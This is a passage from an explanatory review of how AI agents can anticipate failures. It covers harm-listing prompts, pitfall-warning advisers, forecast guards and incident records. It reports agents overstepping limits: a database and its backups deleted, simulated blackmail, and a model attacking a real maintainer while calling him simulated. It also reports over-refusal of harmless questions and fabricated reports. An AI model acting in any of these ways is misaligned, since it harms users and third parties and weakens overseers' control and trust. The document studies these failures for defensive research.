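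The service receives only the final answer. Training then makes the whole of each better-scoring output more likely, including its list of harms. An output that lists the wrong harm therefore gets the same reward as one that lists the right harm if their final answers score the same.

### Results with and without training

The main test was TRIDENT, a set of 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine. Three judge models rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are averages over three small models, Gemma-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3-8B:

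| Method | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No method | 3.22 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 3.21 |
| Prompt with a safety instruction | 2.62 |
| InvThink prompt | 2.19 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 2.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 1.89 |
| InvThink fine-tuning | 1.84 |
| InvThink fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 1.57 |

The InvThink prompt, which is only a few lines of text, did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. After a model had completed both stages of training, the lists of harms added about 0.3 points.

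Kim and colleagues also tested the InvThink prompt in Anthropic's "insider threat" scenarios, in which a model works as an agent in a simulated company and faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict over its goals. Averaged over a wider range of models, the prompt reduced blackmail by 90 percent and attempted murder by 44 percent. The three small models did harm in only 4 to 7 percent of trials without the prompt, and in 2 or 3 percent with it.

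After both stages of InvThink training, the small models took no harmful action in five sets of 100 trials. For each set, Kim and colleagues give a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 3 percent on the rate of harmful actions. Pooling the 500 trials would lower the bound to about 0.6 percent, if the trials were independent. But models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took harmful actions in only 1 or 2 percent of trials, so most of the improvement didn't require lists of harms.

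These scenarios involve actions, whereas TRIDENT scores answers, but they still differ from the disk-space example. An agent that writes a blackmail message already has all the facts that make the message harmful and only needs to weigh them properly. The disk-cleaning agent first has to connect the folder with the nightly job.

### A forward question called a premortem

InvThink's prompt tells the model to list ways the request "could lead to" unsafe, incorrect, unethical or harmful outputs, and to identify any risks. This wording presents harm as a possibility, not as something that has already happened. Kim and colleagues didn't test a version that states the harm as a fact, so their results are evidence for asking about harms in a structured way, not for assuming failure.

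### Whether the listed harms produce the gain

Step-by-step reasoning brought almost no improvement, so extra reasoning alone can't explain the InvThink prompt's results. A safety instruction brought a little more than half as much improvement as InvThink. Kim and colleagues say the two prompts used similar numbers of tokens, and conclude that a model needs a framework for finding specific failures. However, they found that safety tended to rise with the number of tokens across methods, and that InvThink stayed close to this trend, so length may explain part of its advantage.

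Listing more harms didn't always help. When Kim and colleagues asked for between one and eleven lines of inverse reasoning, a model with 32 billion parameters did best with two to five and slightly worse with more. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, hardly benefited from extra lines.

In one example, listing possible harms did not change a model's answer. A user asked how to make a strong chemical reaction with things from the kitchen. Given only a list of three risks, Qwen-3-8B still described a mixture that gives off toxic gas, though it warned against trying it. When the context also explained how each risk could hurt someone, the model suggested baking soda and vinegar. The bare list contained items such as "Enabling Dangerous Experiments", which would fit almost any question about chemistry. The explanations may have helped because they were more specific, mentioning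 particular household chemicals and toxic fumes. This is only one question, and Kim and colleagues don't give a success rate for each version.

They also ran a controlled comparison, which should have been more informative. They rewrote 23,063 training examples so that the model listed positive goals instead of harms, with the same requests, structure and total length. Then they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-2.5-7B on each set:

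| | Trained to list harms | Trained to list goals |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT harmfulness | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Successful attacks on StrongREJECT | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless questions refused on XSTest | 98% | 98% |

StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Listing harms first had no advantage over listing goals first, but both models had learned to refuse nearly everything, collapsing into what Kim and colleagues call "the same refusal-machine". Such models will look equally safe whatever they write first, so the comparison can't show whether listing harms makes a difference when a model is still trying to help. Neither model went through reinforcement learning.

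Other training studies suggest that assessing harm makes models safer, even when the reasoning is short. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), the training examples had three steps: understanding the problem, assessing its harmfulness and responding accordingly. Removing the assessment made models substantially less safe, while removing either of the other steps mainly hurt their reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that short and even template-based safety reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, but that training without any reasoning failed to improve safety or made reasoning worse.

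The effect doesn't hold for every model. When *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed safety reasoning from its training data, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 29.5 to 44.4 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters, but fell slightly, from 29.6 to 27.0 percent, for one with 0.6 billion. All these experiments are about whether to comply with a request. A short assessment may be enough for that, because the danger is usually in the request itself, but it might not be enough to discover that a job depends on a folder.

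### Refusals, teachers and larger models

TRIDENT contains only harmful requests, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. On XSTest, the fully trained Qwen-3-8B correctly refused 92.7 percent of the harmful questions but also refused 36.1 percent of the harmless ones. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each refusal of a safe request lowered these figures to 92.0 and 32.0 percent. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the model refused harmless questions before training, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal InvThink caused.

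An agent that stopped sound actions at this rate would be nearly unusable. If 10 in every 1,000 actions were harmful, as in the earlier example, fewer than 3 percent of the actions it stopped would be harmful. The questions in XSTest are deliberately difficult, so this overstates the problem for ordinary work, but a safety-only reward clearly doesn't solve it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the teacher and one of the three judges, which could have favoured its own way of writing. InvThink also ranked first under each of the other two judges, so this probably isn't a serious problem. The teacher's ability may matter more. Kim and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen-3-8B with a weaker teacher, gpt-oss-safeguard:

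| Training, including reinforcement | TRIDENT harmfulness | SafetyBench accuracy | Harmful insider actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.62 | 85% | 2% |
| InvThink, Gemini as teacher | 1.22 | 89% | 0% |
| InvThink, gpt-oss-safeguard as teacher | 1.43 | 84% | 2% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that InvThink's benefit comes from its structure, not from the teacher's knowledge. Their figures only partly support this. With the weaker teacher, the advantage on TRIDENT fell by half, and there was none on the other two tests. The ordinary training used the dataset's original answers, whereas the InvThink examples paired each list with a new answer written to respect its constraints, so some of the gain may come from imitating better answers.

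Kim and colleagues trained only small models, and the InvThink prompt did little for some of the larger ones. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini all scored between 70 and slightly over 73 percent for safety on TRIDENT, whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, safety or a list of harms. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 68 percent with a safety instruction to 75 percent with InvThink. Current models are stronger than any of these, so the prompt may improve them less.

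### Warnings learned from failed runs

The adviser mentioned in the previous section is called the Pitfall Anticipation World Model. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Wang and colleagues built this one from Qwen3.5-27B and had it advise Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights they couldn't change. The agent proposes an action, and the adviser either gives no warning or describes the failure the action would lead to. After a warning, the agent may choose a different action or go ahead.

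The adviser determines when to give advice, so its use doesn't depend on the agent requesting it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tend not to consult a world model even when it would help, and that this tendency is stronger in more capable agents.

To create the training data, Wang and colleagues ran the agent three times on each training task, about 4,000 runs in all. They processed the runs as follows:

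1. When a task had both failed and successful runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared them and found the first action that took the failed run off course.
2. It wrote a short forecast of what that action would lead to.
3. If every run had succeeded, it looked for avoidable detours. If every run had failed, the researchers reran the task with the correct solution as guidance, to get a success for comparison.
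4. Every other step received a label that tells the adviser to stay silent.

The annotator had access to each run's outcome, so its warnings could easily have included facts that nobody could have known in time. Its instructions therefore required it to base each warning on what the agent had seen by that step and to express later discoveries as conditions. For example, it could warn that a sales report tends to come back empty if it is set to daily figures while its date range covers a month. In the science tasks, entering a room and not finding the object didn't count as a mistake, because the agent had to look somewhere. These instructions guard against hindsight bias better than an ordinary review of a failure does.

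The annotator also had to write forecasts rather than commands. A forecast such as "The report will probably come back empty" leaves the agent to decide what to do, and the agent can compare it with the current page. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether commands would have worked less well.

After fine-tuning on these labels, the adviser was trained jointly with the agent through reinforcement learning. Its reward depended on the result of the task, so training reinforced a warning when the run containing it did better than other attempts at the same task.

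### What the warnings added

The tests used 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and 165 web tasks from WebArena-Lite:

| Help for the agent | ScienceWorld tasks solved | Web tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| A successful run of a similar task | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Written advice before starting | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| A prediction of the next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
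| A forecast up to the next milestone | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| Pitfall warnings, fine-tuning only | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Pitfall warnings, with reinforcement | 78.9% | 80.4% |

The full method raised the success rate by 24.3 points in ScienceWorld and 7.7 points on web tasks. But before reinforcement learning, giving the agent warnings was barely better than showing it a successful run of a similar task. The agent mainly lacked knowledge of the environment, and a successful example supplied much of that knowledge.

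Reinforcement learning added another 7.5 points in ScienceWorld and 5.4 on web tasks. In ScienceWorld, Wang and colleagues also gave most of the other methods this extra training, and the warning method still scored higher. On web tasks, only the warning method received it, because it was expensive, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the extra training.

An earlier experiment tested whether warnings were the useful part of a broader forecast. When a filter passed on only forecasts of trouble, the agent solved 65.2 percent of the ScienceWorld tasks, close to its result with every forecast, and queried Claude 27 times per task instead of 37. On web tasks, it solved 72.9 percent with the filter, almost the same as with no help.

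The mix of labels in the training data also affected how often the adviser warned the agent. Most steps in the original data carried the silent label, and an adviser trained on that data warned at only 3 percent of ScienceWorld steps. The agent then solved 67.2 percent of the tasks. With equal numbers of warnings and silent steps, the adviser warned at 26 percent of steps and success rose to 72.3 percent. With twice as many warnings as silent steps, the adviser warned at 47 percent of steps and success fell to 69.9 percent. Wang and colleagues apparently chose the best mix by its results on the test tasks, which would make the final figures slightly too favourable.

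ScienceWorld contains one action that closely resembles an irreversible tool call. The agent must "focus on" an object to mark it as the target, and can't undo this. In one task, the target is the substance tin, and focusing on a tin cup fails the attempt. A warning that the cup is merely made of tin is specific, and the agent can check it by rereading the task. But the adviser's instructions already mention the tin cup and explain that focusing is irreversible, while the agent's general instructions don't. Some of the benefit may come from that extra information, although the other forecasting models received similar hints and helped less.

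The same adviser also improved four other models that it hadn't trained with, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, so some of what it learned about pitfalls applies to more than one agent. Wang and colleagues don't report how many warnings were correct, so readers can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from their results.

### Rewarding the result

The final stage of training for both InvThink and the pitfall adviser rewards the result, so a warning that sounds perceptive but doesn't help earns no extra reward. This is a clear advantage, but the approach also has two weaknesses.

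The first is that a reward for success alone discourages caution, as Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, point out. Suppose that success earns 1, and that failing or stopping to ask the user earns 0. An agent with a 2 percent chance of success then does better on average by trying than by stopping, even if a failed attempt destroys a database. If stopping safely earns b and a harmful failure costs c, the agent should act only when its chance of success p satisfies

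p − (1 − p)c > b

With b = 0.3 and c = 1, the model should act only when its chance of success is above 65 percent. Arora and colleagues found that adding an intermediate reward for a safe fallback makes training brittle on its own, so they also changed the training method. InvThink's reward instead favors refusal, because it measures only safety and a refusal scores well.

A result can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with what a warning says. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this directly. They used a guard that forecasts the consequences of each proposed action and can block it until the agent revises it. Then they tampered with the forecasts. These scores, out of 100, are for Qwen3.5-27B on a set of digital office tasks:

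| Feedback from the guard | Keeping to safety rules | Completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| The result of trying the action in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Irrelevant text scored better on safety than a real forecast, but an agent that gets less done has fewer chances to break a rule. The content of the forecasts mattered mainly because it let the agent finish its work. Most of InvThink's safety tests measure only harm, so they would not show this kind of effect. Researchers could apply the swap test described earlier to InvThink by giving the model a list of harms written for a different request. If its answers became just as safe, the particular harms listed would not be the cause of the improvement.

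Forecasts didn't reliably improve safety when the agent could choose whether to consult them. Zhao and colleagues tested four agents on the office tasks. The agents changed their actions after about 90 percent of consultations, but safety improved in at most 20 percent of the assessed cases.

### Rewarding the forecast

A developer can instead score the anticipated risks against what happens later. *ANTE* (2026) does this with coding agents, which make forecasts as they work and receive a score once the run shows whether those forecasts were right. The trained agent predicted whether its own attempt would succeed about as accurately as a separate judging model that could see the correct solution.

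Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, compared different rewards for a guard that first predicts how a run will continue and then decides whether it is safe. Their illustration resembles the nightly job: an agent is about to update a graphics driver for one project, which would break an earlier project that needs the old version. The reward for a forecast S is

r = (1 − λ) × (similarity of S to the recorded continuation) + λ × (average reward of the verdicts based on S)

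With λ = 0.5, the two parts count equally. The researchers also trained versions with only one part:

| Version of the guard | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Unsafe runs in long plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 68.0% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Similarity only | 35.1% | 8.9% | 19.5% |
| Usefulness only | 39.2% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| No forecasts | 52.6% | 9.2% | 21.1% |
| True continuation supplied | 68.0% | 4.1% | 5.3% |

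Training with either reward alone made the guard slightly safer than it was without forecasts, but it also interfered with far more ordinary work. A forecast can closely match the future but omit the one event that matters, or it can lead the guard to the right verdict without being true. With both rewards combined, the guard performed almost as well as one that could see the future. The results for long plans call for some caution because Xiong and colleagues don't report how many harmless long plans the guard stopped.

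For the disk-cleaning agent, the equivalent would be to reward a premortem both for naming the cause that later appears and for leading to the right decision about the folder. A premortem that named the nightly job would then receive a higher reward than one that mentioned backups, even if both led the agent to leave the folder alone.

### Imagined failures and recorded ones

A teacher model such as Gemini can generate possible harms for any request within seconds, including harms that have never occurred, without an agent having to cause damage first. But nobody checks these harms against real events, so the student model may learn only to write plausible-looking lists.

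Recorded failures tie each warning to something that went wrong, although a model still has to judge which step caused it. They are also harder to collect, and an adviser trained on them learns only about the environment they came from. Wang and colleagues had to run each web task that changed a site on its own isolated copy, so that one run wouldn't affect the next. A company that wanted to record harmful deletions would also need copies of its servers.

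Simulation falls between the two. In JANUS, models played both the agent and its tools, which made it safe to create drastic failures. But those failures happened only because a model wrote that they did, and a simulator with no information about nightly jobs won't simulate one breaking.

Recordings can also mislead if they end too early. Suppose an agent deletes old_exports, a folder that an overnight job needs, and the recording stops as soon as the disk has enough free space. The deletion then goes into the training data as part of a successful run. An annotator finds no detour and gives the step the silent label, so the adviser learns not to warn agents before similar deletions.

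## Records of what went wrong when agents acted

Records from a live system can capture delayed failures like the nightly job's. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed one such set. Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect notes, write digests and send messages. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, 22 failures in the live system went unnoticed for a time while every automatic check passed. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, traced the causes of each failure and sorted them into five classes:

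| Class (incidents) | Example | What a premortem would have had to name |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment (1) | A monitoring script crashed on malformed text and stayed dead for a week. | This machine's version of a standard tool can't read such text. |
| Wrong design assumptions (4) | A component looked for a file in three places and ran without its filter for five days. | The file is in a fourth place. |
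| Swallowed or diluted errors (5) | An evening digest failed twice with the message "Bad Gateway". | Daytime jobs use up the backup provider's free quota. |
| Fabrication (4) | A model turned stray error messages into a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis". | Error messages go into the same channel as the data. |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics (8) | A finished daily job never ran. | Nobody added the job to the schedule. |

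The reasons in the right-hand column are specific. An agent could check most of them by reading a file or printing a schedule, but thinking of them would have been harder.

Most of these were faults in the software around the models, so there was often no single action to examine beforehand. In one exception, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md. It treated the file as a place for notes, but the surrounding software reserves it for control instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the model answered every message with a fixed code, which the software removed before sending, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. A rule that triggers premortems only for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders would have missed this action, because writing a note looks harmless. Wu's remedy was to block the model's file tools from writing to reserved files.

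Checks can also mislead. One backup failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, and this was recorded as normal in the diagnosis. The disk-cleaning agent could make the same mistake if it lacked permission to read the job schedule and took an empty result to mean there were no jobs.

### Old checks and new failures

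Wu checked whether the system's automated audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught the problem. The audit could not have fully prevented any of them, though it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it missed a kind of problem nobody had thought to check for. For 13 of the 15 incidents (87 percent), the checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class.

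The zero is less striking than it looks, because the collection includes only incidents that got past the automatic checks. The 87 percent is an assessment of what the new checks cover, not a count of recurrences they stopped. But Wu tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should detect, which makes the figure more credible.

A premortem could have a hit rate well above zero, because it is supposed to describe new faults, while these tests looked for faults that somebody had already described. But the people and models that write the premortem may have the same blind spots as those that wrote the tests. Wu recommends asking "what could break that we would not notice?" and tried something similar by sabotaging the system in 16 ways, six of which probed suspected blind spots. The exercise found real gaps in the defences, and Wu added checks until they caught all the sabotage,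 but nobody knows how many incidents this prevented.

The 87 percent figure carries over better because it supports giving a reviewer a list of past mistakes, as PreFlect does. Such a list can keep the same kind of failure from happening again without anyone having to imagine it.

Wu's postmortems also suggest that a premortem doesn't have to predict the exact event that starts a failure. Nearly every incident had a trigger, something that spread the damage and something that hid it. The invented platform crisis began with a malformed character, which nobody would have predicted. But anyone reading the code could have seen that error messages went into the data channel, and redirecting them stopped the whole chain of failures. Similarly, a premortem in the disk-space example could notice that the nightly job sends out a report even when its input is missing. Fixing that would help no matter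 who deletes the folder or why.

### Guessing instead of looking

Failures within a single run are easier to collect. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model attempted ten kinds of office task 30 times, such as creating files, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Four patterns of failure recurred. The warnings below are invented examples of what a generic premortem might contain:

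| Pattern | Generic warning | What the agent needs to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without looking, such as guessing a database's structure | "I may have the column names wrong." | The database's tables and columns |
| Replacing something missing with a plausible substitute | "I may be using the wrong item." | Whether the requested item exists |
| Being misled by irrelevant data | "Some of this data may not matter." | Which files or tables contain the answer |
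| Breaking down under load, with malformed tool calls or endless repetition | "I may get a command wrong." | Nothing in the environment |

A generic list could cover all four patterns, but the agent would still have to inspect the environment to resolve any of the first three. For a guessed database structure, the check is always the same, so a developer can require the agent to list the tables and columns before its first query. This makes a premortem unnecessary for that failure. Requiring the check is probably safer than advising it, because the agents in the planning tests described earlier rarely inspected the state before acting.

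Irrelevant data is harder to deal with, because the agent finds it through the same search that turns up the facts it needs. In one of Roig's tasks, the agent has four spreadsheets, and the instructions don't mention that only one contains relevant data. An agent that opens all four has the facts it needs, along with three files that could mislead it. A useful premortem would have to identify the particular file that looks relevant but isn't.

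Some wrong guesses produce errors that let the agent correct them. Another task requires the agent to create files in a folder that doesn't exist yet. If the agent assumes the folder exists, it gets an error message and can then create it. A query that uses the wrong table may return a believable number with no error, so checking first matters much more there. All three models are now old and ran without extended reasoning, so current agents probably make these mistakes less often.

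### A deleted production database

An agent's mistake can do more harm in a live system than in Roig's tests, where a wrong guess loses a point. In April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to run their businesses. It also deleted all the backups attached to the database's storage volume. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

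According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It deleted a volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token whose permissions extended to the live system.

The danger of this command was already known. On 13 April, another Railway customer had accidentally deleted the volume that held its live data. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the documentation mentioned this.

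| What somebody could have found out beforehand | What a premortem could have named |
|---|---|
| The task was in staging, but the token also reached the live system. | The volume belonged to the live system. |
| The command allowed no grace period. | The company couldn't undo the deletion. |
| The backups were attached to the volume. | The backups disappeared with the database. |

The reason "I deleted something in the wrong environment" is generic, but it was the true cause here. The agent could have acted on it by checking which environment the volume belonged to, and a developer could require that check before every deletion.

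The specific danger was that the same command would also delete the backups. The usual warning about backups would have been less helpful, because an agent worried that there were none might have looked, found several and gone ahead.

This comparison is made with hindsight. After the database is gone, three important facts are easy to pick out from everything the agent could have looked up. The case shows that a premortem could have identified the cause, but it doesn't show whether one would have.

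Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data. Railway already delayed deletions, but the agent's command bypassed the delay, and the company then closed that gap. Wherever the developer can set up a delay, it is a better remedy than a premortem because it protects customers even when the agent fails to foresee the harm.

In another case, Claude Code did advise its user, Alexey Grigorev, against having a new website share infrastructure with his course platform, DataTalks.Club. Grigorev went ahead because he didn't think separate setups were worth the trouble and cost, Tom's Hardware reports. The agent later destroyed the platform's live system, including its database and recovery snapshots. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

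### Recognising a harm and refraining from it

The PocketOS agent may not have realised what it was deleting. That explanation is much weaker for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave several models internet access and turned off some safety filters for a cybersecurity exercise. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its own model, Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer unconnected to the exercise, while describing the people it targeted as simulated. No harm resulted.

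*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers took the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 was continuing its task and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. With each edited summary, they had the model continue the task in a simulation and, separately, asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and whether it was allowed.

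With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds, but the attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The model had the same facts in both versions, so this comparison distinguishes recognising a harm from refraining from it. If the model had attacked only because it lacked those facts, its attacks should have become rarer as its answers improved. Even a premortem that always identifies the true cause won't prevent the harm if the agent never acts on it.

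Adding a direct prohibition worked much better than giving the facts alone. When Järviniemi and colleagues also included a section ordering the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is still far too many, though developers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might be more effective.

The experiment doesn't quite test a premortem, because the researchers asked their questions separately and Mythos 5 didn't have its own answer in context when it decided what to do. A premortem would put that answer in the context first, which might make the model hold back.

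Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs included explicit written reasoning about harm to real people, so a warning in the context is not always enough to prevent an attack. But those figures leave out any runs in which the same reasoning persuaded the model to stop. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 5 and several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task when they held back, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Recognising a harm therefore seems to restrain some models much more than others. People can also recognise a risk without doing more about it. Participants in Gandhi's study named causes of failure but did no more to prevent them.

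Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also seemed more aware that it might be in a test. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

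Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every step of its attack, and the further it had gone, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. In 18 of 25 runs, another model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen along the way pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence favoured a link in only one run. A premortem late in a task may therefore get a worse answer than the same prompt early on.

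Telling Mythos 5 to investigate didn't help either. It always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the person was real. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it is hard to say what a fair reading of the evidence would have been. But the model's bad arguments all favoured continuing. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. This is a good reason to have a different model, one that isn't trying to finish the task, judge the results of a check.

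All of this comes from cybersecurity exercises in which the attack looked to the model like a way to succeed. The disk-cleaning agent can free space by other means, so it would give up much less by heeding a warning about old_exports.

### Averted failures and missing comparisons

Wu's incidents and the lost databases are all failures, so we can't learn from them how often the same warning signs precede actions that turn out fine. Suppose 18 of 20 recorded disasters involved a token that could reach the live system. If 85 percent of harmless deletions also involved such a token, finding one would raise the odds of disaster by only about 6 percent (0.90 ÷ 0.85 = 1.06).

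Roig's runs and AISI's do include successes or harmless runs, which makes them better for estimating how common a problem is. But neither collection includes a comparison group that did a premortem first, so they can't show whether a premortem would have changed the results.

Incident records don't include averted failures, which can make a useful premortem look useless. If a company runs premortems on ten deletions that would have gone wrong and stops eight of them, its incident archive will contain only the two that the premortems failed to stop. Someone who read only the archive could conclude that premortems never work.

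False alarms are just as hard to detect. If the disk-cleaning agent doesn't delete old_exports, the folder is still there the next morning whether or not the nightly job needed it. To tell false alarms from correct warnings, a company would have to log every command that an agent withdraws after a premortem, then run a sample of those commands on a copy of the server and wait for the overnight jobs to finish.
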